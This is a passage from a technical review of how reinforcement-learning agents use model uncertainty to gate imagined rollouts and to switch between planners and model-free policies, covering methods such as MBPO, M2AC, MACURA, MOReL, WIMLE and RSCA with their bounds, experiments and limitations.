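The neural-network row fits this pattern less well. The networks never learned that the prize lights come on. As a side effect, they predicted a mixture of familiar and very rare states whose values differed widely. The Monte Carlo measures worked because of this mistake, since sampling easily detected the spread in values. The bounding boxes grew too wide because each layer of the network received loose bounds from the layer before it. Neural networks also have no natural list of possible outcomes, so Talvitie and colleagues trained them to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of each variable. Outcomes rarer than that can fall outside the box, which makes the method somewhat sensitive to the distribution again.

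The differences were smaller on Acrobot. With regression trees limited to 100 leaves, planning without a gate did much worse than Q-learning, but every selective method avoided this drop in performance. The one-step variance of Abbas and colleagues did best, which Talvitie and colleagues could not explain, and the other selective methods roughly matched Q-learning. When Talvitie and colleagues added a state variable of pure noise, all the selective methods beat Q-learning with trees and learned faster than it with networks of eight hidden units. With these networks, the range-based measures, including bounding boxes, did clearly better than those based on variance. The bounding box was seldom the best choice, but it never led to a failure in these experiments and did well more consistently than any other measure.

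Bounding boxes also can't replace an ensemble, because the bounds come from data and may be too narrow where there is little of it. Talvitie and colleagues leave this problem to future work. For each method on each task, they also tried several temperatures and picked one by comparing the agent's returns with those of Q-learning. Any measure with a low enough temperature comes close to Q-learning, so part of the safety in these results comes from having Q-learning's score to tune against, which an agent doesn't have when its environment changes after training.

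## M2AC, MACURA and MOReL: discarding or ending imagined rollouts

STEVE and its successors use the model only to improve the value targets of real transitions. Other agents train directly on imagined transitions. Their gates discard some of these transitions or end the rollouts that produce them, and the agent falls back on its real data.

### Short rollouts from real states

Most of these methods modify MBPO (model-based policy optimization). *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which trains an ensemble on recorded transitions and uses it to generate data for the model-free algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). MBPO starts imagined rollouts of k steps from many randomly chosen recorded states, and a randomly chosen ensemble member makes each prediction. SAC then makes 20 to 40 updates per real step, more than is usually stable for model-free algorithms.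 Because the rollouts start from recorded states, they can be much shorter than the task. Many short rollouts can cover a 1,000-step task while leaving model errors only a few steps to compound.

Janner and colleagues bound how far the real return η[π] of a policy can fall below its return under this scheme. The bound depends on two errors. The first, ε_m, is the model's error on data from the policy that collected them. The second, ε_π, is the distance between that policy and the current one. Both use total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With r_max as the largest possible reward:

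$$\eta[\pi]\ge\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\Big(2+\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\epsilon_\pi+k\,(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)\right]$$

In words, the real return is at least the imagined return minus a penalty for changing the policy and a penalty for using the model. Longer rollouts shrink the first term in the square brackets, because less of the imagined return depends on the old policy, but every imagined step adds to the second term.

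Taken literally, the bound implies that the model should never be used. Each extra rollout step reduces the first term by at most ε_π and increases the second by ε_m + 2ε_π, so the penalty is smallest at k = 0. Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic because the bound doesn't account for the model's ability to generalize. They trained a model on one policy's data, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error as the policy changed. The error grew, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

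They therefore derived a second bound from ε_m′, the model's error under the current policy. The first term loses its leading factor of 2, and the second becomes kε_m′. An extra step now tightens the bound as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps if ε_m′ is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.11.

The best rollout length depends heavily on the model's error, which varies from state to state, so a single k is as crude as a single horizon in value expansion. MBPO changes k only with training time. Its schedule for Hopper raises k from 1 to 15, and someone has to find a schedule for each task.

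Short rollouts are still a strong baseline. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO after 300,000 steps matched the return that SAC reached after 3 million. SAC with equally frequent updates but no model data learned only slightly faster than standard SAC. On Hopper, one-step rollouts (k = 1) kept much of the benefit. The Hopper model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced a worse policy than short ones. The policy's returns in the model also tracked its real returns closely, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate returns, so there was little sign that the policy was exploiting model errors that a gate could block. All these results concern learning speed and final return in the environment where the agent trained.

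### M2AC: keeping the most certain share

In *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, Pan, He and colleagues (2020) introduced Masked Model-based Actor-Critic (M2AC), which filters individual transitions instead of relying on a single rollout length. Its mask M(s, a) equals 1 where the agent may use the model and 0 elsewhere.

The theory behind it considers a hybrid rollout, which follows the model until it first reaches a state and action with M = 0 and follows the real environment from then on. Let ε be the model's largest error among the permitted pairs, and let w(t) be the probability that the rollout is still in the model at step t. The real value of an action then satisfies

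$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge\tilde Q^{\pi}_{\text{mask}}(s,a)-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}w(t)$$

Only errors at permitted pairs can make the imagined value too high. The designer can reduce the gap by excluding the pairs with the largest errors, which lowers ε, or by using the model for fewer steps, which lowers w. If γ = 0.99, rewards go up to 1 and ε = 0.01, the gap can reach 19 with ten full steps in the model, compared with a maximum possible return of 100. If w is 0.25 at each of those steps, the gap is below 5. Unlike MBPO's bound, this one has no penalty for moving away from the old policy.

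An agent cannot run the hybrid rollout because that would require setting the real environment to an arbitrary imagined state. M2AC approximates the rollout by training on a mixture of real transitions and permitted imagined ones. The largest error ε is also unknown, so M2AC controls w instead. It ranks each batch of imagined transitions by uncertainty and keeps a fixed share, the least uncertain.

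For the ranking, Pan and colleagues use a One-vs-Rest score. The member k that generated the transition predicts a bell curve p_k. The algorithm merges the other members' predictions into a single bell curve p_−k and computes the KL divergence between the two:

$$u_k(s,a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\Vert\,p_{-k}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

With one-step rollouts, M2AC keeps the half of the batch with the lowest scores. With longer rollouts of up to H_max steps, it keeps a fraction (H_max − h)/(2(H_max + 1)) of the transitions at step h, counting from zero. For ten steps, this fraction falls from about 45% at the first step to 5% at the last and averages 25%. M2AC also subtracts a small multiple of the score, 0.001u, from the reward of each transition it keeps.

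In the main version of M2AC, a rollout continues after a transition is rejected, and later transitions can still enter the training data if they rank well. Pan and colleagues also tried stopping at the first rejection, as the theory assumes, but this performed worse, which they attribute to less varied imagined transitions. The theorem therefore doesn't quite cover the version that worked best. A rollout that continues after a bad prediction can also land in a state the robot could never reach, and the model can then make confident predictions from there.

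On four standard simulated tasks, M2AC matched the best model-free method with about a fifth of the data. With one-step rollouts it did about as well as MBPO. With rollouts of 4, 7 or 10 steps, MBPO's performance dropped quickly, while M2AC's could improve. The main gain was therefore that M2AC tolerated a badly chosen rollout length, which matters when the length can't be tuned.

Pan and colleagues also added random disturbances to every action in the half-cheetah and walker tasks, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. They compared returns after only 25,000 steps on the half-cheetah and 50,000 on the walker, averaged over ten runs. M2AC clearly beat MBPO throughout. On the half-cheetah, M2AC's return was insensitive to rollout length even at the highest noise level, but on the walker it fell as rollouts grew longer.

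The agent trained with the same disturbances it later faced, so these tests show robustness to aleatoric noise, not to distribution shift. They measured return early in learning, and results after so few steps are weak evidence of final performance.

In the noisiest half-cheetah task, performance did not depend strongly on the exact share of imagined samples kept. Keeping a constant 25% worked well, and the only setting that clearly hurt was keeping 90% in long rollouts. The One-vs-Rest score beat two alternatives, one of which compared each member with the whole ensemble, including itself.

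### MACURA: ending a rollout where the models disagree

A fixed share takes no account of how good the batch is. Suppose a gate has to choose among four imagined transitions at two stages of training:

| Uncertainty scores | Keep the best half | Keep scores below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 90, 100 (poor model) | Keeps 60 and 80 | Keeps none |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (good model) | Keeps 1 and 2 | Keeps all four |

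Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) used a threshold for this reason in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*. Their algorithm, MACURA, ends a rollout as soon as the uncertainty score reaches a limit κ, and discards the transition that reached it. The agent may use the model in the region of states where the score stays below κ.

The theory resembles M2AC's but concerns a region of states. If the model's error inside the region is at most Δ, the imagined return up to the moment of leaving it exceeds the real return by at most

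$$2r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,(t+1)\,\Delta$$

where T is the last step before either the imagined or the real trajectory leaves the region. Without discounting, a ten-step rollout accumulates 55 times the penalty of a one-step rollout, even though no single step exceeds the limit. MACURA therefore also caps every rollout at ten steps. The agent can't observe when the real trajectory would have left the region, so the algorithm uses the imagined one as a substitute, on the assumption that the two stay close.

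#### The score and the threshold

MACURA compares every pair of ensemble members. For members e and f, it constructs an intermediate bell curve N_ef, whose mean lies closer to the more confident member's prediction. It then averages the KL divergences from both members to this curve:

$$u_{\mathrm{GJS}}=\frac{2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{f<e}\tfrac12\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(N_e\Vert N_{ef})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(N_f\Vert N_{ef})\Big]$$

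This is the average geometric Jensen–Shannon (GJS) divergence. It has an exact formula, unlike the divergence from each member to the mixture of all members, so it can be computed at every imagined step. If two members predict the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by d, their divergence is d²/(8σ²).

M2AC's One-vs-Rest score depends on which ensemble member made the prediction. If that member sits in the middle of a scattered ensemble, the score grows only with the logarithm of the scatter, while the pairwise GJS score grows with its square. Frauenknecht and colleagues compared the two on a simulated pendulum whose true dynamics they knew. The GJS score was low where the model's error was low, but the One-vs-Rest score was noisy and was low around the upright position, where the error was high.

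To set the threshold, MACURA looks at the first step of each rollout, which starts from a recorded state. In round j of rollouts it takes the 95th percentile û_j of these first-step scores, averages the percentiles over the K rounds so far, and multiplies by a factor ξ:

$$\kappa=\frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\hat u_j$$

If the average percentile is 40 and ξ is 5, rollouts end once the score reaches 200. The first-step scores serve as the reference for familiar inputs, although only the states are sure to be familiar. The current policy chooses the actions, which may not have been tried in those states before.

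In MACURA, a rollout from a well-explored state can run for all ten steps, while others end after one step or produce no data because their first transition fails the test. On the walker, MACURA's rollouts were short at first and grew longer as the model improved, whereas M2AC's average length stayed constant and MBPO's was always one step. MACURA also scales the number of learning updates to the amount of imagined data available, reaching slightly more than 40 per real step late in the walker runs. The same number of updates made MBPO and M2AC unstable.

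#### Results and ablations

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested MACURA on five simulated robots, with five runs each. The runs lasted from 125,000 steps on Hopper to 400,000 on the half-cheetah. MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and M2AC on most tasks, especially the humanoid and Ant, and its final return matched or beat SAC's. It also beat MBPO and M2AC on the half-cheetah with the three noise levels from the M2AC paper.

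The main comparison gives MACURA an advantage, however, because its agent added "pink" noise to its actions, random variation that persists over several steps and helps exploration, while the MBPO and M2AC agents acted without added noise. With pink noise and a finely tuned schedule, MBPO could compete with MACURA in some environments, so MACURA's clearest advantage over MBPO may be that it needs no schedule. Frauenknecht and colleagues also had to write their own version of M2AC because no public code was available, and they struggled to make it stable.

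They changed one part of MACURA at a time on the humanoid:

| Change | Effect on the humanoid |
|---|---|
| M2AC's ranking instead of a threshold | Substantially lower return |
| One-vs-Rest score instead of GJS | Good up to a return of about 7,000, then divergence |
| Ensemble variance, or variance of the means, as the score | Worked, but less well than GJS |
| κ fixed at 300 or at 150 | Unstable, at different stages of training |
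| 20 updates per step throughout | Moderately lower return |
| No exploration noise | Substantially lower return |

The self-adjusting threshold started high and fell during training. An early policy can learn from rough data, but a good policy needs more accurate predictions to improve further.

A strict gate can also harm learning. On the humanoid, a range of middling values of ξ worked well, but high and low values destabilized learning. High values let through bad predictions. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that low values restrict the imagined data to such a narrow set of states that the critic overfits. They present ξ as the only setting that needs tuning, but they used values from 0.3 on the walker to 30 on Hopper, so a designer can't simply reuse an old value on a new robot.

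When Frauenknecht and colleagues extended the half-cheetah runs from 400,000 to 1,000,000 steps, both MBPO and MACURA became unstable, despite MACURA's gate. They attribute this to repeated training on similar data. The MACURA experiments measure learning speed and final return in runs of standard length, and none of them changes the environment after training.

### MOReL: treating unfamiliar territory as failure

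MACURA does not penalize the state where it ends a rollout. The value target for the last transition kept still includes the critic's estimate for the next state. If that estimate is too high, the policy will steer the agent toward that state, the agent will eventually reach it in the real environment, and the new data will correct both the critic and the model. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, cannot correct the error this way.

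Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020) designed *MOReL* for that situation. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the theory, a pair is known if the total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics is guaranteed to be at most α. Since nobody can compute that distance, the practical version labels a pair unknown if u_max, the largest distance between any two ensemble members' predictions, exceeds a threshold.

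MOReL then builds a pessimistic copy of the learned model. Known pairs behave as the model predicts, but every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. Here κ is a penalty, not MACURA's threshold. The agent trains entirely inside this copy.

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99 and κ is 1. A plan that stays among known pairs and earns 0.5 per step has a return of 50. Another plan would earn 1 per step in the real environment, for a return of 100, but in the pessimistic copy it enters HALT after three steps and its return is about 3 − 97 = −94. The agent therefore chooses the first plan. The fallback is that the agent learns to avoid unknown pairs, and no second policy takes over if it reaches one anyway.

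The pessimism supports a guarantee about every policy at once. Leaving out a term for inaccurate start states, the return in the pessimistic copy satisfies

$$J_{\text{pess}}(\pi)\le J(\pi)+\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

A policy that does well in the copy must therefore do nearly as well in the real environment, no matter how heavily it was optimized against the model. The copy can also underestimate a policy, by up to the same amount plus (2r_max/(1−γ))·E[γ^T], where T is the first step at which the policy would enter an unknown pair. This extra term is zero for policies that never enter an unknown pair. MOReL can thus find a policy nearly as good as the best one that the data cover, but it may miss a much better policy that the data don't cover.

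The guarantee is useful only when α is very small. In the example above, α = 0.001 allows an overestimate of about 20, but α = 0.01 allows 198, almost the whole range between the worst possible return and the best. The guarantee also assumes that the model is accurate on every pair labelled known, which is false when the ensemble members share a mistake on one of those pairs.

MOPO, a related method from the same year, penalizes uncertainty instead of setting a hard boundary. It trains on the reward r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u is the uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. An agent can then cross a mildly uncertain region if the reward beyond it is large enough. Under MOReL, it can't do so once a state-action pair exceeds the uncertainty threshold.

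The benchmark tests for both methods measured the final return of policies in the simulated environments that had supplied the data. Learning speed, counted in real steps, doesn't apply because the agent collects none. Neither method protects against a later change in the dynamics. HALT exists only in the copy of the environment used for training, so a finished policy that meets a slippery floor has nothing to signal the change and no other policy to fall back on.

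Pessimism can also hurt an agent that can still collect data. Frauenknecht and colleagues object to M2AC's small reward penalty because it can discourage the agent from visiting places where new data would improve the model.

### A knowledge boundary for imagined video

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent filter that both rewards uncertainty and screens it out. It builds on DreamerV3, an agent that compresses camera images into a compact internal state and trains its policy on rollouts of that state. The "knowledge boundary" is the paper's term for the region where the world model predicts reliably. Five small networks predict the encoding of the next image, and the variance of their predictions is the uncertainty score. The agent receives a bonus proportional to this score, which encourages it to explore the edge of this region.

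The filter works in two stages. It first keeps a running mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the scores at each depth t of the rollout, and flags a state if

$$u_t>\mu_t+2\sigma_t$$

It then discards a whole rollout if at least 25% of its states are flagged, which means four or more states in a 16-step rollout. Separate statistics for each depth matter because uncertainty normally rises along a rollout. A version with one threshold for all depths performed worse.

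Liu and colleagues reported results on several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Full method | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator, reward after 100,000 steps | 476 | 375 |
| CARLA, distance driven | 502 m | 391 m |
| CARLA, crash intensity (lower is better) | 3,064 | 2,449 |
| Six robot-control tasks, average score after 1 million steps | 607.9 | 456.5 |

The full method also scored highest on four of five Atari games when training experience was limited. Liu and colleagues picked the robot tasks and games partly because DreamerV3 did poorly on them, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. In CARLA, the filter alone beat DreamerV3, and combining it with the exploration bonus did best.

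The higher crash intensity is a concern for a method meant to make driving more robust. Some of it may come from driving further, since crash intensity divided by distance is nearly equal, at 6.1 and 6.3. An uncertainty penalty has also raised collisions in other work. These experiments measured performance after a fixed amount of training, which combines learning speed with the return reached so far, and did not include a shift.

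A shift would also weaken the filter, because its threshold adapts. The running statistics keep 99.5% of their old value at each update, so after 200 updates they have moved 63% of the way to a new level. If the model becomes less certain everywhere, the threshold soon rises to match. The filter therefore detects rollouts that are worse than the others at the time, and can miss rollouts that are bad in absolute terms. Even this relative detection depends on disagreement rising with error, and imagined rollouts in compressed states can drift while disagreement falls.

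### WIMLE: reducing the weight of doubtful transitions

*WIMLE* (2026) discards nothing. Each imagined transition counts towards the critic's training loss with weight

$$w(s,a)=\frac{1}{1+\sigma(s,a)}$$

while real transitions have weight 1. The uncertainty σ comes from seven world models, each of which generates several possible outcomes from random inputs. It is the standard deviation across all these predictions, so it mixes disagreement between models with randomness that each model predicts.

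The weights fall slowly as uncertainty rises. An uncertainty of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.91, and an uncertainty of 1 gives 0.5, a ratio of less than two. Weights proportional to 1/σ², which the paper's optimality proof covers, would differ by a factor of 100. The bounded formula avoids extreme weights, but the proof doesn't directly apply to it. Very uncertain transitions also keep some influence, so many bad ones could together outweigh a few good ones.

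The paper tested the weights on Humanoid-run, a difficult running task, by setting all of them to 1 and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The agent then learned more slowly, and early in training it could do worse than the version without a model. With weighting, performance improved as rollouts grew from one step to four and then six, and stayed about the same at eight. These results are stronger evidence for the gate than a comparison between complete systems, though they come from one task and five runs.

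Replacing WIMLE's networks with bell-curve models while keeping the weights clearly reduced performance. The original networks can represent several distinct outcomes, such as a foot slipping or holding, where a single bell curve would predict something in between. At the start of training, when bad predictions are most common, the weights were briefly too high for both types of model, which had not yet learned to estimate their own uncertainty.

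Across 40 simulated control tasks, WIMLE learned faster than strong model-free and model-based baselines and matched or exceeded their final returns. On HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks, it solved 8 of 14 tasks, while BRO and SimbaV2, two recent model-free algorithms, solved 4 and 5. The main experiments measure learning speed and final return in unchanged environments. The designer still has to choose the rollout length for each task, which MACURA was designed to automate.

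### From simulated tasks to physical robots

Choosing a random ensemble member at each step adds the members' disagreement to the rollout as though it were noise in the environment, so over many steps the imagined future becomes far more random than the real one. MACURA's successor, Infoprop, addresses this by combining the members' predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. It uses the remaining disagreement to estimate how much information each step loses about the environment, and ends a rollout when the running total of this loss, the accumulated uncertainty, exceeds its second threshold.

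Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a test of this method on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over unless its controller reacts quickly. The robot collected data, a computer cluster retrained the models and the policy, and the robot then drove with the new policy. After 11 minutes of real driving, it clearly outperformed a conventional planning controller. This shows fast learning on hardware, but comparing it with a conventional controller doesn't show how much the stopping rules contributed. The models also kept learning from the robot they controlled, so the test didn't show how a fully trained agent would handle new conditions. *WIMLE* reports that Infoprop was uncompetitive on Humanoid-run, which suggests that its strengths may not carry over to much more complex bodies.

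RWM-U (uncertainty-aware robotic world model) applies the offline approach to physical robots. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained policies in a learned model and, as in MOPO, subtracted an ensemble-based penalty from the reward. They ran the resulting policies on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and report better performance than from model-based training that ignored uncertainty. They evaluated the finished policies, including on hardware, where small differences from the training data are hard to avoid. Testing whether the penalty protects against a particular shift would require changing one thing after training, such as the robot's load or the floor's friction, and comparing policies trained with and without the penalty.

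## Switching between a planner and a model-free policy while acting

The agents in the previous section use their gates only during training. An agent that keeps both a planner and a model-free policy can also choose between them at every step while it acts. In several recent systems, the policy acts by default and a planner takes over when something looks wrong. The more obvious safeguard would do the reverse, letting the planner act by default and switching to the policy when the dynamics models disagree.

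### Control by the less uncertain system

The best-known theory of such switching comes from neuroscience. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain has a planning system and a habit system, and uses whichever has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. The planning system, which they associate with the prefrontal cortex, searches a learned tree of consequences. The habit system, which they place in the dorsolateral striatum, stores a single value for each action in each situation, much as a model-free critic does.

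Experiments on rats can distinguish the two. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellet less appealing, for example by feeding the rat beforehand, and count how often it still presses when no food arrives. A planner would predict the unwanted pellet and stop pressing, but a stored value stays high until new experience corrects it. Moderately trained rats press less, while extensively trained rats keep pressing unless the task offers two actions with two different rewards. Entering the magazine, the action closest to the food, seems to stay sensitive to the pellet's value even after long training, though Daw and colleagues consider this evidence less persuasive.

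In their model, each system holds a probability distribution over the value of an action, and the system with the smaller variance supplies the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a)] & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}[Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a)]<\mathrm{Var}[Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a)]\\ \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a)] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the planner estimates an action's value at 0.5 with a variance of 0.01, and the habit system estimates it at 0.8 with a variance of 0.04, the agent uses 0.5 because that estimate has the lower variance, regardless of which value is higher.

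The planner's variance comes from limited knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes and from "computational noise", which grows with each step of search and represents the shortcuts any real search must take. The habit system has no such noise, but it needs more data because a reward changes its value estimates for earlier actions only gradually. The planner therefore has lower variance early in training. Both systems assume that the task may change, so old observations lose weight and neither variance falls to zero. After long training, the habit system controls the lever press, which requires an extra step of search, while the planner still controls the magazine entry. With two actions and two rewards, each action gets less experience and the planner continues to control both steps.

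These simulations match the pattern in the rats, but the lever press shifts towards habit because of computational noise that Daw and colleagues assumed. The rule also has the same weakness as STEVE's weights, because it selects a planner with a small variance even when the planner's model is wrong.

Later studies of people are broadly consistent with this account. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, found that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex shifted participants towards model-free choices. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019) reports that activity in another prefrontal area tracked the reliability of both the model-based and model-free systems, most strongly that of the more reliable system on each trial. *Hierarchical Action Control*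 (2019) cautions that animals in the lesion studies that stopped responding to changes in a reward's value may have had trouble retrieving what they had learned, and had not necessarily reverted to habit.

Daw and colleagues also describe a mixed strategy, in which the planner searches partway and uses the habit system's stored values for the branches it has not explored. At each stage, the planner would compare uncertainties to decide whether to search further or fall back on the stored value. This resembles STEVE's choice of horizon, but it happens while the agent acts instead of during training.

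### APAC: a habit that calls on a planner

*A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems* (Fard and Trappenberg, 2017) presents the Arbitrated Predictive Actor-Critic (APAC), an agent with both a planning controller and a habitual one. APAC controls a simulated two-joint arm and has 30 steps to bring the hand within 0.5 units of a target. The habitual controller is DDPG, the model-free algorithm that STEVE was built on. The planning controller is an inverse model, a network that takes the arm's current and desired positions and outputs the joint movements to get there. It is a planner only in a loose sense, because it does not search over action sequences. A separate forward model predicts where an action will take the arm. All these networks learn from the same stored experience, which begins with a period of random movement.

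The habit controls the first two steps of every reach. From the third step on, it keeps control if the critic's latest prediction error is below a threshold:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',a')-\hat Q(s,a)<1$$

Otherwise the inverse model chooses the action. The error δ concerns the habit's value estimates, so the rule does not test the accuracy of the internal models. The published condition also uses δ rather than its absolute value. If a movement turns out much worse than the critic expected, δ is a large negative number, which satisfies the condition and leaves the habit in control.

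Fard and Trappenberg compared APAC with versions that always used one controller, training 50 copies of each for 1,000 reaches. The inverse model alone reached nearly every target after about 100 reaches. DDPG, the habitual controller, matched it when the target stayed in one place, but its success rate dropped by about 20% when the target moved between reaches. APAC stayed close to the inverse model's success rate even though DDPG chose more than 80% of its actions after about 300 reaches. APAC sometimes needed extra corrective movements. It was still the fastest of the three with moving targets, assuming a planned action takes three times as long as a habitual one, an arbitrary ratio chosen for illustration.

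Two of the tests made the internal models less accurate. In one, both segments of the arm grew by 0.001 units per step after the first 100 reaches. The inverse model still performed well on its own, while APAC and DDPG became slightly less successful with a fixed target. The arm grew slowly and the networks kept training, so the inverse model had time to adjust.

The other test hid the arm and the target after the first step, so the agent had to rely on the forward model to predict the arm's position. It stopped when the model predicted that the hand had arrived. With moving targets and an arm of constant length, the inverse model left the hand about 0.4 units from the target on average, just inside the target zone, while APAC left it about 1 unit away. With a growing arm, the distances rose to about 0.7 and 1.5. Switching to the habit did not avoid the forward model's errors, because the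 habit used the same predicted position as input. Fard and Trappenberg conclude that a better arbitrator should suppress habits when the agent cannot see.

### RSCA: disagreement brings in the planner

RSCA (Robust State-Certainty Adaptive; Li, 2026) switches from a fast policy to a planner when disagreement between dynamics models rises. The policy trains under normal conditions and then stays frozen. The planner simulates 50 ten-step action sequences in an ensemble of five dynamics networks and refines them three times. The uncertainty score U is the size of the variance among the five networks' predictions, averaged over several candidate actions.

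The gate turns this score into a probability α_t that the planner will choose the next action:

$$\alpha_t=\beta\,\alpha_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(k\,(U(s_t)-\tau)\big)$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input grows, and equals 0.5 when U reaches the threshold τ. Li sets τ to 0.5 and the steepness k to 10. The coefficient β is the fraction of its previous value that the probability α_t keeps at each step, so with β = 0 it depends only on the current score. With β = 0.9, if disagreement jumps from very low to very high, α_t is only 0.1 after one step and does not pass 0.5 until the seventh. It takes equally long to fall below 0.5 after the disagreement ends.

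#### Stronger gravity

Li's main test uses CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, and raises gravity from 9.8 to 15 m/s². SAC's average return fell from 480 to 120, while the return of a planner that acted at every step fell only from 500 to 450. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill, RSCA matched the constant planner while planning on about 60% of steps, so the gate saved computation there. Hand-written reward functions also helped the planner, including a bonus for speed on MountainCar.

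Changed physics does not directly affect disagreement among fixed models. But Li's models were retrained every ten steps on the latest 1,000 transitions, and the members can disagree when those data mix old and new physics. Stronger gravity can also tip the pole into unfamiliar positions, where the members may disagree. Retraining matters for the fallback too, because it gives the planner a chance to learn the new physics, while the frozen policy cannot learn.

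RSCA switches to its planner when the five networks in its ensemble disagree about what will happen next, but the planner uses the same networks. It simulates its candidates in all five and averages the predicted rewards, with no penalty for disagreement. Averaging cancels some individual errors, and replanning at each step limits the damage from the rest, but the disagreement is still a reason to doubt the planner. RSCA therefore makes sense only if the policy is even less reliable in the same states. That seems to be true of CartPole under strong gravity, but a high score there does not show that it is true of other tasks.

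#### What the gate's memory costs

Li compared a gate without memory (β = 0) with a smoothed gate (β = 0.9) as gravity increased. At 15 m/s², the gate without memory had no failures, while the smoothed gate failed in 20% of episodes, probably because it kept using the fast policy for several steps after that policy had stopped being adequate. The test used a "heuristic" planner, so the result is evidence about the timing of the switch more than about the quality of learned planning.

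Memory reduced switching when Li added noise to the state that the ensemble received. At the highest noise level, the agent switched controllers an average of 25.1 times per episode without memory and 1.0 times with it. The controllers still received the true state, and Li reports no improvement in failure rates, so the test shows less switching but not better control. Memory also doesn't prevent all switching, because the published algorithm draws the controller at random at every step. When the selection probability α_t stays at 0.5, the agent changes controller on half of its steps on average.

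This is a small, single-author study with ten random seeds on the simpler tasks and five on the larger robots, and some of its results conflict. Li reports the extra failures from memory as 20% in the ablation but about 3% elsewhere. The study's main finding is hysteresis, meaning that the agent switches back to the fast policy at a lower gravity than the one at which it switched away. Li measures the hysteresis as 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the main experiment, but as almost zero in a later ablation with the same β and a full store of experience. The delay in switching back follows directly from the formula, but its effect on failures needs a larger test.

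### Learning when a plan is worth its cost

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how much planning would help or how long it would take. *Value-of-Information based Arbitration between Model-based and Model-free Control* instead uses uncertainty to estimate the value of the information from planning. It reports better results than Q-learning with and without replayed experience. Both baselines are model-free, so the results don't show whether switching is better than always planning.

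In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a separate network, the meta-policy, to choose between a single action from a reactive policy and a short, medium or long plan, which the agent then carries out to the end. Each action takes one unit of time, and each step of planning adds half a unit. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, while ten reactive actions take 10, so the plan is worthwhile only if acting reactively would take more than five extra steps.

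The reactive policy is an ensemble of four networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. The meta-policy receives the ensemble's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of all three. Its input excludes the environment's state, because including it could make the meta-policy fail in unfamiliar states just as the reactive policy does. For continuous actions, the uncertainty is the variance of the four proposed actions. For discrete actions, it is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities, which is also high when all four networks spread probability similarly across several actions.

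The meta-policy did better than every fixed strategy in all five environments, averaged over 30 training runs. Returns are negative because they count time, and values closer to zero are better.

| Environment | Meta-policy | Best fixed strategy | Reactive share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push (a puzzle with irreversible moves) | −24.3 | −44.7, medium plans | 44% |
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door) | −25.1 | −27.2, medium plans | 24% |
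| Fetch (a robot arm among obstacles) | −12.2 | −30.0, long plans | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −24.5, long plans | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −41.2, short plans | 20% |

Removing the uncertainty signal lowered the average return from −24.1 to −36.8, and removing the history lowered it to −43.5. Most of the decline was in Box Push. In the other environments, the meta-policy could often infer from its progress that the reactive policy was stuck. The ensemble's current disagreement was thus useful, but a record of the agent's progress was at least as useful.

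Because the planner had an accurate model of the environment, the experiments mainly test when to stop trusting a policy, not when to stop trusting a model. Labiosa and Hanna came closer to testing the latter when they added random disturbances to the actions. Plans then went wrong partway through, and the meta-policy learned to rely on them less. The reactive share of choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. However, the meta-policy learned this from rewards while training with the noise. If the noise had first appeared after training, it would have had no signal that plans had become less reliable. The meta-policy also trained on the tasks that were unfamiliar to the reactive policy, so the experiments do not test how well it chooses on wholly new tasks.

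In a final experiment, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions. Its uncertainty fell, and the meta-policy gradually stopped calling the planner in all three environments tested. Daw and colleagues described the same shift from planning to habit, but here the time planning takes drives it.

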